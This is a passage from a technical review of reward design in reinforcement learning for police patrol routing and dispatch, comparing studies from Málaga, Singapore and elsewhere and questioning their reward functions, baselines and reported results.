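The idea for the coverage index came from the *predictive accuracy index*, which criminologists use to judge crime forecasts. It divides the share of later crimes that fall inside the predicted hotspots by the hotspots' share of the map. In Málaga, the researchers could have built the target map from reports up to 2016, for example, and scored the patrols on reports from 2017 and 2018. The coverage index also gives full credit for a single ten-minute visit at any time of day, so a badly timed patrol can score as high as a well-timed one.

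The researchers wrote a greedy rule as a baseline, in which each patrol moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest score. They regard it as a minimum standard. They left out a leading method for robot patrols because it relies on idleness. They also discuss route planners that collect as much value as possible within a travel limit, but don't test one. The results can therefore show whether learning beats looking one step ahead, but not whether it beats ordinary optimisation.

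The following results are for patrols that start on the highest-crime cells and have information about everything within six cells.

| Zone | Patrols | Top 3%: greedy rule | Top 3%: learned | Top 20%: greedy rule | Top 20%: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 76% | 87% | 18% | 55% |
| 3 | 5 | 76% | 100% | 31% | 76% |
| 3 | 10 | 82% | 100% | 44% | 92% |
| 9 | 2 | 57% | 93% | 17% | 48% |
| 9 | 5 | 63% | 95% | 20% | 75% |
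| 9 | 10 | 89% | 100% | 35% | 87% |
| 10 | 2 | 29% | 61% | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 55% | 61% | 33% | 36% |
| 10 | 10 | 81% | 53% | 50% | 54% |

The learned patrols are clearly better in zones 3 and 9, and the gap is widest for the top 20 percent of cells, where planning a long route matters more. They also beat the greedy rule in every comparison in these zones when they have information about cells up to three steps away, but their results are erratic when they have information only about adjacent cells. In one such experiment in zone 9, with ten patrols starting at random places, training failed and the patrols reached only 39 percent of the top cells, compared with 66 percent for the greedy rule.

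In Zone 10, by contrast, the greedy rule reached 80.6 percent of the top 3 percent of cells with ten patrols starting at hotspots. The learned patrols reached at most 59.1 percent from the same start and 61.8 percent from random starts. The top 3 percent is about 35 cells, and the patrols start on ten of them. The 53 percent score in the table therefore means that the ten patrols together found fewer than ten further hotspots in eight hours.

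In the published results for zone 10, the greedy rule is ahead of the learner in 33 of the 72 comparisons, although the journal article describes the learner as beating it "in almost all cases". The article's headline figures, over 90 percent of the top 3 percent of cells and 65 percent of the top 20 percent, are for zones 3 and 9. The best scores in zone 10 were 71 and 54 percent.

The researchers suggest that zone 10 was harder because it is larger and its hotspots are further apart. They think more communication, better tuning, or more steps in a shift with less time in each cell might help. Scoring the greedy rule's routes with the learner's own reward would help narrow down the cause. If those routes earn more than the learned ones, training failed to find a better policy. If they earn less, the reward itself leads patrols away from the hotspots, and better training could make the coverage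 worse.

Zone 10 also casts doubt on Palma-Borda and colleagues' conclusion that ten patrols are unnecessary, which they base on finding no difference between five and ten. The conclusion is fair for the top 3 percent of cells in zones 3 and 9, nearly all of which five patrols already reach. But for the top 20 percent, going from five to ten raises coverage from 76 to 92 percent in zone 3. In zone 10, the greedy rule's coverage of the top cells rises from 55 to 81 percent, so the extra patrols could have covered more of those cells, but the learned policy didn't send them there.

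The reward is also a poor guide to how many patrols a zone needs. In zones 3 and 9, teams of ten received the lowest rewards during training, because there were too few unvisited cells for all the patrols and they were penalised for revisits. But these teams often had the highest coverage. A police force that chose the team size with the highest reward would choose too few patrols for broad coverage.

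### Letting a place regain its value

A unit that has just left a hotspot doesn't need to return at once, but it may need to return later, which counting visits doesn't capture. In the Esri simulator, Wilson and colleagues instead used time, giving each beat a security level calculated with *survival analysis*, a set of statistical methods for the time until an event, in this case a violent crime. The level falls as the beat goes without police presence, faster in some beats than in others, and the learner receives a penalty each time it drops.

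Such a measure penalises staying in one place, since the levels elsewhere keep falling. A beat patrolled in the morning is worth visiting again in the afternoon. In the simulation, units stayed around the high-risk areas but still covered the district broadly. However, the security level assumes that a visit makes a beat safe again, and it applies to the whole beat, so it can't guide the choice of streets within it.

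*Multi-officer Routing for Patrolling High Risk Areas* uses more recent crime data. Its planner, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, weights each place by the density of crime there over the past three days at the relevant time of day. It combines this with the predicted chance of a crime and the priority of that type of crime. The weights change daily, whereas Málaga's map is the same on every shift. But three days of data from a single street corner will often contain one crime or none, so the weights may reflect chance as much as risk.

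Roy and Srivastava's method learns where patrol cars should park from the locations of emergency calls, which are updated as new calls come in. It can also take fuel and other costs into account.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk-aware Multi-objective Patrolling Route Optimization Method using Reinforcement Learning*, attach crime values to roads instead of cells. According to Palma-Borda and colleagues, the patrols in this method choose routes by these values and aim to cover both the hotspot roads and as much of the network as possible. These aims conflict once a unit has covered the hotspot roads, because it can then either repeat them or move on to quiet ones, and someone has to decide how many quiet roads are worth one more pass along a hotspot road.

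### Flat rewards and revisit limits

A coverage reward doesn't need to use crime data. Ghasemi and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Adaptive and AI-Driven Vehicle Patrol Scheduling with Integrated Emergency Response*, schedule a fleet of security vehicles that checks places such as banks overnight. A central controller, trained with PPO, chooses where each vehicle goes next. Each visit adds 0.5 to the reward, regardless of location. Missing an emergency subtracts 50, as does breaking a rule about revisits. Either penalty cancels the reward from 100 visits, about as many as three vehicles can make in a twelve-hour night.

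With a flat reward per visit, a vehicle could shuttle between two neighbouring banks all night. Whether a revisit rule prevents this depends on how it is defined, and Ghasemi and Ebrahimi describe theirs in two ways. When they set out the problem, they define a maximum gap between visits to a place, for example 30 minutes, which penalises vehicles for staying away too long. When they describe the training, they refer to a minimum interval between visits, which penalises vehicles for coming back too soon.

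The results suggest how short the interval between visits can be. A visit takes five minutes and the average drive takes 15, so 25 vehicles make about 75 visits an hour and need ten hours to visit all 750 places once. No schedule could return to every place within half an hour. The learned policy reached 689 of the 750 places in a night, or 92 percent. That is good coverage if each place needs only one visit, but most places then go unwatched for the rest of the night.

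Across all the tests, the learned policy made more visits than a hand-written scheduling method and handled 98 percent of emergencies, compared with 83 percent. It also required more driving. With 20 vehicles and 1,000 places, the distance covered was about 850 km a night, compared with about 615 km under the hand-written method. Ghasemi and Ebrahimi attribute the difference to the extra visits. The reward includes no penalty for distance, so training favoured shorter routes only when they saved time for more visits.

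A revisit penalty can also leave some repeat visits unpenalised. In *Spatiotemporal Risk-Aware Patrol Planning*, Majumdar, Awasthi and Szolga (2025) train simulated driverless patrol cars on crime records from Washington, DC, and test them on Seattle too. A forecasting network predicts the risk in each zone. The reward penalises a car for revisiting low-risk zones too often and for failing to visit predicted hotspots.

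Majumdar and colleagues' deep Q-network still visited the same high-crime zones repeatedly and covered the rest poorly. They attribute this to overestimated Q-values and reduce it with a *double* deep Q-network, in which one network chooses the action and another estimates its value. The reward, as they describe it, is another reason, because it penalises revisits to low-risk zones but not to high-risk ones.

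They also measured how evenly the patrols were spread in relation to crime. Their index is 0 if every ward gets visits in proportion to its crime and close to 1 if a few wards get nearly all the visits. The article first reports 0.19 for the policy trained with PPO and 0.26 for the double deep Q-network, but later reports about 0.87 for both. It explains how the researchers calculated the higher figures and notes that some wards with significant crime got few visits or none. If the higher figures are right, neither learner spread its patrols well, despite the penalty for missed hotspots.

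### Rewarding presence when something happens

A different approach is to reward a patrol for being in the right place when an incident occurs. Patrols rarely receive this reward, because most are nowhere near an incident most of the time, so learning is slow. Barbosa and Petty (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Environment Synthetically Augmented with Digital Pheromones*, address this by adding information to the map. They tested the method on naval ships and Somali pirates, not on police.

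A *digital pheromone* is a number attached to a place that fades unless it is renewed, like an ant's scent trail. In a typical version, each attack adds 1 to the number for the place where it happened, and the number then shrinks by, say, 10 percent a day, so about 0.48 is left after a week. Places with several recent attacks have high values, which gives the learner a signal to guide it between attacks.

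Barbosa and Petty also use *fictive learning*, which means learning from actions not taken. After an attack, the program can work out how a ship would have done in other positions and update its estimates for those positions too, so each rare attack produces many updates instead of one.

In a simulation that replayed the 899 pirate attacks recorded from 2005 to mid-2012, its ships responded successfully to 333 on average, while the real navies had managed 139. The comparison favours the simulated ships because the replayed pirates attack at the same times and places wherever the ships are, whereas real pirates could see warships and go elsewhere.

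The same problem would be worse for police. If patrols deter crime, a reward for being present at crimes gives nothing to a unit whose presence kept a street quiet, and a unit would get more reward near crimes that its presence doesn't prevent. Fictive learning would also go wrong, because it assumes that the crime would have happened even if a patrol had been there.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

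Designers often add a bonus only to help the agent learn, but the bonus can unintentionally change the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target and rewarded it for getting closer, but didn't penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

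F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. This is *potential-based shaping*. Over T steps, nearly everything in the discounted sum cancels:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀ Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero at the end of every run, only −Φ(first state) remains. That amount is the same for every policy, so the bonuses can't affect which policy is best. In a task that never ends, discounting alone makes the last term vanish. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

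This could help with the isolated hotspot in the earlier example. If the potential is −2 times the number of steps to that hotspot, then, ignoring the discount, each step closer adds 2 to the reward and each step away subtracts 2. A patrol that walks out and back gains nothing overall from these adjustments, but on the way out it gets a signal at every step before it reaches the hotspot.

Málaga's first-visit bonus is close to potential-based shaping. The state includes the number of visits to each cell, so the potential could be the total of all bonuses earned so far. Without a discount, the change in potential at each step is exactly the bonus for the newly visited cell. But the potential also has to be zero at the end of the shift. The reward would have to subtract all the bonuses at the last step to meet that condition, and it doesn't.

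The bonus therefore changes the best policy. Suppose a patrol has two steps left and is standing on a cell worth 200 that it has visited once. Without the bonus, staying would earn 10 and then 6.7, for a total of 16.7, while moving through two new cells worth 10 each would earn 1 per cell, for a total of 2. The patrol should stay. The bonus raises the total for the two new cells to 102, so the patrol should move.

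The penalties in the Málaga reward also fail the test. A patrol that crosses a poor cell loses 12.5 and never gets it back, so the total depends on the route. The revisit penalties used by Ghasemi and Ebrahimi, and by Majumdar and colleagues, fail for the same reason.

These bonuses and penalties can be justified even though they change the best policy. Palma-Borda and colleagues wanted patrols to stop crowding, which the earlier reward favoured in at least some situations. A bonus that left the best policy unchanged would not have fixed that. The first-visit bonus partly aids training and partly defines what patrols are for, so its value of 50 needs a justification in terms of policing as well as a good learning curve.

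Wilson and colleagues penalise the learner when a beat's security level drops. If they also gave an equal reward whenever a visit restored the level, the rewards and penalties would be differences in potential. They would then cancel out over time, except for the levels at the start and end, and over a long patrol a unit would earn almost nothing more by visiting beats than by parking at the station.

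## How can one reward cover both patrol presence and response delay?

The patrols in the Málaga experiment never had to answer a call. A reward that covers both patrol and response must specify how much patrol presence an on-time arrival is worth. In Singapore, Joe and colleagues proposed a reward that they say does this without anyone choosing weights.

### The shift as a timetable

The model divides a police sector into hexagonal areas about 2.2 km across and a 12-hour shift into 72 ten-minute slots. In each slot, a unit either patrols an area or drives between areas, and each area's minimum patrol is measured in slots.

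A timetable's *presence* measures how much useful patrol it contains:

presence = (slots spent patrolling − slots missing from areas' minimums) / all slots

Seven units have 7 × 72 = 504 slots. Suppose they patrol for 420 of these, and the areas are 15 slots short of their minimums in total. Presence is then (420 − 15)/504, or 0.80. If an incident takes one unit off patrol for 11 slots, and its absence adds 11 slots to the shortfall, presence drops to (409 − 26)/504, or 0.76.

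A lost slot counts twice if it leaves an area below its minimum, and once otherwise. After every area has its minimum, it makes no difference where the units patrol, so a unit could spend the rest of the shift in one quiet area without lowering presence.

When an incident comes in, the program chooses which unit to send, when that unit sets off, and a new timetable for the whole sector. To minimise disruption, Joe and colleagues cap the share of slots in which the new timetable can differ from the one set at the start of the shift. Changes count towards this cap as the shift goes on, so a late incident may go unanswered because the cap has been reached, even if a unit is free. The researchers assume that extra officers from elsewhere will deal with it.

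### Repairing a broken timetable

Inserting an incident into a timetable usually breaks it. The program repairs it with an *ejection chain*, a series of small fixes in which each fix may cause the next fault. A unit may have the wrong amount of time to drive between two areas, which makes the timetable impossible to follow, so the program fixes these faults first. An area may also fall below its minimum patrol, but this only lowers presence.

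Suppose the areas form a three-by-three grid, numbered 1 to 9 from the top left. After an incident, a unit has one slot to get from area 1 to area 5, but the drive takes two. The program can add a driving slot, so that the unit reaches area 5 later and may be late for its next visit. Or it can send the unit to area 2 or 4, which are only one slot away, and leave area 5 short of patrol. In that case, the program's next fix is to move some patrol time to area 5 from an area that has more than it needs.

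At each step, the program scores the possible fixes and usually takes the best one. It sometimes picks one at random, since a fix that looks worse now may lead to a better timetable later. The chain ends when no faults remain, when the program reaches a timetable it has already tried, or when the changes exceed the limit. Following one chain instead of several made the program about five times faster, with little loss of quality.

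The program runs this procedure for every combination of unit and departure time, which takes less than ten seconds per incident on average.

### Learning what a timetable is worth

Two repaired timetables can have the same presence but leave the sector in very different positions for the next incident. One might have all the units at the northern end, for example. Joe and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the future reward from a timetable. The program picks the decision with the highest value of

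immediate reward + 0.99 × estimated future reward

The network scores the repaired timetable that results from a decision. This avoids computing a Q-value for every possible action, which would be impractical because the set of possible timetables changes with each incident. The repair procedure uses the same estimates to choose between fixes, so learning affects both the choice of unit and the new timetable.

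Training took 10,000 simulated shifts and about 40 hours on an ordinary computer, according to Joe's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Coordinate Real-World Multi-Agent Dynamic Routing and Scheduling* (2022). Incidents arrived at random at an average of two an hour, or about 24 per shift.

All the incidents were synthetic, because the real police data are classified. The program also receives the duration of each incident as soon as the incident occurs, which is information a dispatcher doesn't have.

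### The reward, and the weight inside it

The reward for each decision is

R = response score × presence after − presence before

The response score is 1 if the unit arrives within the target time, 0.5 if it arrives late, and 0 if no unit can go. In the earlier example, presence fell from 0.80 to 0.76:

| Response | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 × 0.76 − 0.80 | −0.04 |
| Late | 0.5 × 0.76 − 0.80 | −0.42 |
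| None | 0 × 0.76 − 0.80 | −0.80 |

Joe and colleagues say that this reward, unlike a weighted sum, doesn't require anyone to set weights. But the 0.5 acts as one. The presence before the decision is the same for every option, so on immediate reward an on-time response beats a late one whenever

presence after the on-time response > 0.5 × presence after the late response

A late response that did not reduce patrol presence would earn 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.80, or −0.40. An on-time response would still be preferable if it cut presence from 0.80 to 0.41. That drop is nearly 200 slots, or more than 16 hours of patrol even if every lost slot counts twice. A single incident will rarely take up that much patrol time. In practice, the immediate reward therefore prioritises on-time arrival, and presence mainly affects the choice between units that can all get there in time.

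If a late response scored 0.9 instead of 0.5, an on-time response would have to leave more than 90 percent of the presence that a late one would to earn the higher reward. Choosing 0.5 is as much a judgement about policing as choosing a weight in a sum, though it is harder to recognise as one.

Multiplying the two scores also makes the penalty for lateness depend on the amount of patrol. A late response lowers the reward by 0.40 when presence is 0.80, but by only 0.20 when presence is 0.40. Lateness is therefore penalised least in the sectors with the least patrol, and nothing in policing obviously justifies that. If the missing slots outnumbered the patrolled ones, presence would be negative, and a late response would receive a higher reward than one on time. Average presence in the published results is 0.71 or higher, so negative values are unlikely to have affected them.

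The response score is the same whether a unit arrives one minute late or thirty. If no unit can arrive within the target time, the immediate reward is highest for the response that preserves the most patrol presence, however long the caller waits.

The program can also deliberately delay a unit's departure. Joe and colleagues explain that this could keep the unit free for a more urgent incident, or allow more incidents to get an on-time response later. Only the second reason applies in their model, because incidents have a place, a time and a duration but no priority, so a noise complaint and a stabbing that take equally long to handle would count the same.

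### Results in four sectors

Joe and colleagues compared their method with three others. The first is a short-sighted rule that maximises only the immediate reward. The second is the nearest-unit rule, which human dispatchers commonly use. The third is a two-stage method that uses a deep Q-network to learn which unit to send but doesn't use learning to repair the timetable. All of them use the same repair procedure.

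The table shows the change in on-time responses relative to the short-sighted rule, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Sector | Units | Areas | Joint learning | Two-stage | Nearest unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 14 | +18.4% ± 1.9 | +16.0% ± 1.8 | −11.7% ± 1.7 |
| B | 4 | 23 | +36.6% ± 9.1 | +24.1% ± 10.6 | +48.5% ± 10.4 |
| C | 3 | 6 | −5.1% ± 1.7 | −22.4% ± 2.5 | −6.2% ± 2.0 |
| D | 7 | 23 | +33.9% ± 5.3 | +0.8% ± 4.0 | +10.1% ± 5.6 |

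Joint learning succeeds most clearly in Sector D, which is large, has few units for its size, and contains areas that need very different amounts of patrol. The two-stage method gains almost nothing there, probably because, as Joe and colleagues suggest, its repair procedure doesn't learn.

In sector B, sending the nearest unit did best, although the confidence intervals overlap. This sector has only four units for 23 areas, so there may often be only one that can arrive in time, which leaves a more sophisticated dispatcher few alternatives.

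In sector C, joint learning did worse than the short-sighted rule. Joe and colleagues attribute this to the sector's small size, which leaves few decisions to make. That would explain why planning ahead gains little, but not why it does worse. The network's estimates may have been inaccurate enough to cause worse decisions. Or the policy may have given up some on-time responses for more patrol, which is included in the reward but not in the table.

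Joe and colleagues describe their method as statistically better than both the two-stage and nearest-unit methods in three of the four sectors, but it is clearly ahead of both only in sector D. In sector C, its lead over the nearest-unit method is about one percentage point, well within the margin of error, and in sector A the intervals for the two learned methods overlap.

The synthetic data also limit what these results can show. The same process generated the training and test incidents, so the network could learn where incidents tend to happen and meet the same pattern in the test. Real patterns vary by day and season, and Joe and colleagues acknowledge that a police force would probably need to train separate policies for different kinds of day.

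Wong, Joe and Lau (2023), in *Dynamic police patrol scheduling with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, approached the same problem differently by training a policy to choose from ready-made dispatch rules, which then reschedule the patrols. Their method needed less training time and found better solutions than an existing reinforcement learning method that relies on a hand-written search procedure.

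### Multiplying or adding

The usual way to combine two aims is a weighted sum, such as 0.5 × response score + 0.5 × presence. Joe and colleagues trained their method with two such sums in the two largest sectors:

| Sector | Reward | On-time responses per shift | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Product | 16.3 | 0.77 |
| A | 0.7 response + 0.3 presence | 14.2 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.5 response + 0.5 presence | 14.0 | 0.81 |
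| D | Product | 14.1 | 0.71 |
| D | 0.7 response + 0.3 presence | 13.1 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.5 response + 0.5 presence | 9.5 | 0.80 |

The product gives more on-time responses and less patrol in both sectors. Joe and colleagues estimate that each extra on-time response takes about 15 minutes of patrol from each unit, or an hour and three-quarters across a sector with seven units. They consider this reasonable, but whether it is a good trade depends on the effects of patrol and fast response, which the simulation doesn't model.

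The results don't show that multiplying is better than adding, because no row in either sector is best on both measures. A sum with a weight of 0.9 on response might match or beat the product, but the experiment didn't include one.

The two kinds of reward also differ in how often they count a loss of presence. Ignoring the discount, and with the timetable unchanged between incidents, the product rewards over a whole shift add up to

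final presence − starting presence − 0.5 × (presence after each late response) − (presence after each unanswered incident)

The "before" value for each decision cancels the "after" value for the previous one, much as in potential-based shaping. A drop in presence at the first incident therefore counts once, apart from its small effect on the penalties for later failures. The weighted sum counts presence again after every incident. If presence drops by 0.04 at the first of 24 incidents and stays there, the equal-weight sum loses 0.5 × 0.04 × 24 = 0.48 over the shift, compared with only 0.25 for a late response.

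So "equal weights" emphasises patrol much more than the name suggests, at least early in a shift. This probably explains some of the gap in the table. It also means the same weights would balance the two goals differently on a day with twice as many incidents. Joe and colleagues are right that weights in a sum are hard to choose, but the product they use instead doesn't remove the difficulty.

An earlier step also used a sum. According to Joe's thesis, an optimiser produced the starting timetables by maximising the share of incidents within reach of a unit plus the share of time spent on patrol, weighted equally.

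In the conclusion to the thesis, Joe suggests learning the reward from what people do, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. For dispatch, this would mean inferring from dispatchers' past decisions how much patrol presence they were willing to give up for a faster response. The learned reward would also reflect any bad habits they had.

### Help from other sectors

In 2023, Joe and Lau extended the method to three neighbouring sectors, with four units each and 62 areas in total. Units can cross into another sector to answer a call or to fill gaps in its patrols.

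The program plans each sector's four units separately. When an incident occurs, it tries assigning the incident to each sector in turn and repairs that sector's timetable. It then improves the timetables one sector at a time until no change to a single sector's timetable helps. The result may not be the best overall, because a better plan might require changing two sectors' timetables at once.

Joe and Lau made two changes to the reward. Extra patrol in an area that already has its minimum now counts for less, which reduces the incentive to leave units in one place. They also replaced the flat 0.5 for lateness with a score that keeps falling:

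response score = e^(−β × minutes late)

The score is 1 for any arrival within the target time, and for later arrivals it falls at a rate set by β. With a β of 0.05, a unit one minute late scores 0.95 and one thirty minutes late scores 0.22.

They tested the full method against versions without some of its parts. The table shows the percentage of incidents with an on-time response:

| Method | All sectors | Worst sector | Seconds per decision |
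|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sectors, with learning | 67.6 | 44.2 | 1.4 |
| Shared learning, without turns | 57.3 | 44.0 | 9.3 |
| Turns, without learning | 62.2 | 47.9 | 23.7 |
| Turns and shared learning | 65.0 | 52.4 | 24.1 |

Compared with separate sectors, the full method raised the on-time rate in the worst sector by 8.2 percentage points but lowered the overall rate by 2.6 points. Joe and Lau attribute the high overall rate of the separate sectors to one sector that has plenty of units for its size and performs very well when those units stay within it. They consider some compromise unavoidable when resources are limited.

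But the reward adds up presence and responses across all three sectors and has no term for the worst-off one, so the more even result is a by-product. A joint planner can always choose not to send help between sectors, so with a perfect search it should earn at least as much total reward as sectors planned separately. The lower on-time rate therefore means that either the search missed better plans or the planner gained something else the reward counts, such as more patrol or shorter delays among the late responses. A police force that wants a minimum standard in every sector would do better to include it in the reward or set it as a constraint.

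The program also learned to maximise a slightly different measure from the one used in the test. The new reward depends on how long the delay is, while the results count only whether a unit met the target. If the method shortened the longest waits, these figures wouldn't show it.

### Who waits under each delay penalty

A *threshold* penalty depends only on whether a response meets the target. A *linear* penalty adds the same amount for every minute of waiting. A steeper penalty, such as the square of the wait, adds more for each minute than for the one before.

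Suppose the response target is 15 minutes and one unit is free. One caller has already waited 20 minutes, and another has just rung. The unit can reach either caller in 5 minutes, then the other 15 minutes later.

| Who comes first | Earlier caller's wait | New caller's wait | On time | Total minutes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier caller | 25 | 20 | 0 | 45 | 1,025 |
| New caller | 40 | 5 | 1 | 45 | 1,625 |

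The threshold penalty favours sending the unit to the new caller, because the response to the earlier caller has already missed the target and can't affect the score. The linear penalty is the same either way. The squared penalty favours the earlier caller, which keeps the longest wait to 25 minutes instead of 40.

Thresholds are common in emergency services, partly because they are easy to report. Most ambulance providers and researchers try to minimise the share of arrivals after a set time, as Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016) note in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*. In one region, their dispatch rule cut late arrivals by 18 percent compared with always sending the closest idle ambulance. But it also lengthened the average response time by 37 percent, so they don't claim it is better in practice. Usanov, van de Ven and van der Mei (2019) also question whether always sending the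 closest fire engine minimises late arrivals.

A penalty that grows linearly with waiting time is simple to build into a learner. *Automated decision-making for dynamic task assignment at scale* (2025) describes a system that assigns tasks to workers. Giving the whole penalty for a case when it was finished didn't work in early experiments, so the system instead subtracts the number of open cases times the minutes since the last decision. Three cases open for five minutes give a penalty of 15, and over time these penalties add up to the total time that all cases spend in the system. A police version that counted waiting callers would penalise one person waiting an hour as much as sixty people waiting a minute each.

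The baseline for measuring delay also matters. *OPTIC-ER* (2025), a learned emergency dispatcher for underserved African communities, uses a penalty that grows linearly with travel time beyond that of the best available choice. If the nearest facility is 40 minutes away, choosing it still earns the full reward. The dispatcher therefore isn't penalised for serving remote places, but the reward also doesn't reflect the long waits there. Each incident is a separate one-step problem, so training doesn't reward holding a unit back for a later call.

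Joe and Lau's 2023 score is close to a linear penalty on the minutes past the target when β is small, and almost a threshold when β is large. In the example above, the unit should go to the earlier caller first if β is 0.05 and to the new caller first if it is 0.1. At either setting, each further minute lowers the score by less than the one before, so the program gains less by hurrying to a caller who has already waited long past the target. With a β of 0.05, the first ten minutes of lateness lower the score by 0.39, but going from 50 to 60 minutes late lowers it by only 0.03.

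That may be reasonable for a burglary in progress, where an officer who arrives fifty minutes late can do little more than one who arrives an hour late. It is harder to justify when someone frightened is waiting at home for an officer. A squared penalty on delay would help protect that person from a very long wait, but unless urgent calls carry a higher weight, it could also send a unit to an old noise complaint before a new assault.

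*Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) bases the delay penalty on the harm that delay causes. For each type of situation, a curve shows how clinical risk rises with travel time, and its slope at any point is the added risk per minute. To decide whether to send a second ambulance as well, the dispatcher divides the penalty for sending it by that slope. If that penalty is equivalent to 2 units of risk and the risk rises by 0.5 units a minute, the second ambulance must offer a chance of saving at least 4 minutes. A smaller saving is enough where the curve is steeper.

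Ambulance planners can base penalty curves for response delay on studies that link response times to survival after cardiac arrest. To do the same, police would need to know how much harm a minute's delay does for each type of call and how much harm a minute of patrol prevents.

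## What is gained by learning patrol and dispatch together?

Repasky and colleagues use a reward that includes only response times and lost calls, so they don't have to decide how much patrol presence is worth. A unit's route between calls matters only because it affects how far the unit will be from the next caller. Their study tests whether units reach callers sooner when a program learns both where units should wait and which unit to send.

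They describe it as the first study, to their knowledge, to optimise patrol and dispatch jointly, though two years earlier Joe and colleagues had trained a program to dispatch units and reschedule patrols, with a reward that did include presence. The newer study works at a finer scale, with units choosing a move every minute instead of following a timetable. It appeared as a preprint in 2024, and *Naval Research Logistics* later published a version.

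### One step of the simulation

At each step, each free unit makes a patrol move within its own beat. New calls then arrive at random. The dispatcher matches free units with waiting calls, but may keep a unit free or leave a call waiting. A dispatched unit takes the shortest route to the call, even if it is in another beat, spends a random amount of time at the scene and then returns to its own beat.

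The waiting list has a fixed number of slots. If it is full when a new call arrives, the new call replaces the one that has waited longest, and nobody ever answers the older call. A real emergency centre wouldn't delete calls like this. The fixed length is convenient for a neural network, which needs the same number of inputs every time.

The simulator also provides the length of each job as soon as a unit is dispatched to it, so the program has the exact time when each busy unit will be free, which a real dispatcher can only guess.

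### How the two parts learn

The patrol units share a deep Q-network, which takes as input each unit's position, how much longer each busy unit will be away, and the location and waiting time of each call on the list. Because all units receive the same reward, a unit can learn to wait near the edge of its beat while its neighbour is busy.

Dispatch uses three other networks. One estimates the total future reward from the current situation. The other two estimate how that total changes when a particular unit becomes busy and when a particular call comes off the list. An optimiser then gives each possible pairing a score:

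score = response time − change from sending the unit − change from removing the call

It chooses the set of pairings with the lowest total, matching each unit to at most one call and vice versa. Suppose one call is waiting, two units are free, and removing the call from the list would raise the expected future reward by 7.

| Unit | Response time | Change from sending the unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
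| 1 | 3 | −4 | 3 + 4 − 7 = 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 5 + 1 − 7 = −1 |

The optimiser sends unit 2, although unit 1 is nearer, because unit 1 is more valuable where it is. If removing the call raised the future reward by only 5, the scores would be 2 and 1. Sending nobody scores 0, which is lower than both, so the call would wait.

The preprint's version of this formula includes the two changes whether or not the dispatcher makes the pairing. Taken literally, it would always favour sending nobody. The trained dispatcher does send units, so this is probably a notation error.

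The networks estimate each change as if no other unit were leaving. But if two units cover neighbouring beats, sending both can do much more harm than the sum of the two separate estimates, because nobody is left to take the next call. Adding the estimates avoids evaluating every combination, but it is least accurate when several units are about to leave at once.

Repasky and colleagues alternate between training the dispatch networks and the patrol network, keeping one part fixed while the other learns. In the simulated grids, dispatch trains first for 20 rounds because it produced larger gains. Four cycles follow, each with five rounds for dispatch and five for patrol.

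Training the patrol and dispatch policies in turns keeps one fixed while the other learns, but they can get stuck where neither would improve by changing alone. For example, if the dispatch policy never sends units across a beat boundary, the patrol policy gains little by keeping units near it, and while units stay away from the boundary, the dispatch policy gains little by sending them across.

### What a lost call costs

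The reward at each step is

R = −(response times of calls dispatched now) − 2 × (waiting times of calls lost now)

Suppose a call has waited 4 minutes and the only free unit is 9 minutes away. Sending the unit incurs a penalty of 4 + 9 = 13. If a new call pushes this one off the list first, the penalty is 2 × 4 = 8. At that moment, losing a call incurs a smaller penalty than answering it whenever the drive is longer than the wait so far.

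A multiplier larger than 2 would make this rarer, but the penalty for a call lost in its first minute would still be very small. A fixed penalty for each lost call would be safer, like the 50 points that Ghasemi and Ebrahimi's security vehicles lose for a missed emergency.

The timing of the penalties causes another problem. A call costs nothing while it waits, because the whole penalty comes when the dispatcher sends a unit or the call is lost. The discount is 0.9 per step, so a later penalty counts for less. For the same call, with each step taken as a minute and the unit staying where it is:

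| What happens | Penalty | Penalty after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| The unit leaves now | 13 | 13 |
| The unit leaves in one minute | 14 | 12.6 |
| A new call pushes this one out now | 8 | 8 |
| A new call pushes this one out in three minutes | 14 | 10.2 |

Delaying a dispatch by one minute adds 1 to the penalty and then multiplies the total by 0.9. This lowers the discounted penalty whenever the response time would be more than 9 minutes. A minute later, waiting again lowers it further for the same reason.

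The reward could instead subtract one point per minute for every caller still waiting for a unit to arrive, much as the task-assignment system does for open cases, so that a longer wait would always lower the reward. Lost calls would still need a fixed penalty, because otherwise losing a call would just end the deductions for it.

### Results on a simulated grid

Repasky and colleagues first tested the method on two square beats of 49 places each, with one unit per beat and three slots on the waiting list. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, which at the rates they set means about 1,125 calls in the busy setting and 625 in the quiet one.

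They compared joint learning with policies that learned only patrol or only dispatch. Where patrol wasn't learned, units moved at random within their beats. Where dispatch wasn't learned, the nearest free unit answered calls in order of priority and arrival. The table shows averages over 100 runs:

| What was learned | Busy: response (steps) | Busy: lost calls | Quiet: response (steps) | Quiet: lost calls |
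|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 131 | 7.07 | 6.6 |
| Patrol only | 9.57 | 124 | 6.24 | 4.6 |
| Dispatch only | 8.13 | 77.5 | 7.16 | 53.5 |
| Both | 8.09 | 79.8 | 5.95 | 3.7 |

In the busy setting, nearly all the improvement comes from dispatch. Learning patrol as well saves 0.04 steps, and the difference in lost calls is small enough to be due to chance. In the quiet setting, most of the improvement comes from patrol, and learning both saves another 0.29 steps. This makes sense because busy units have little time to move to a good position between calls, while a dispatcher with few calls has few choices to make.

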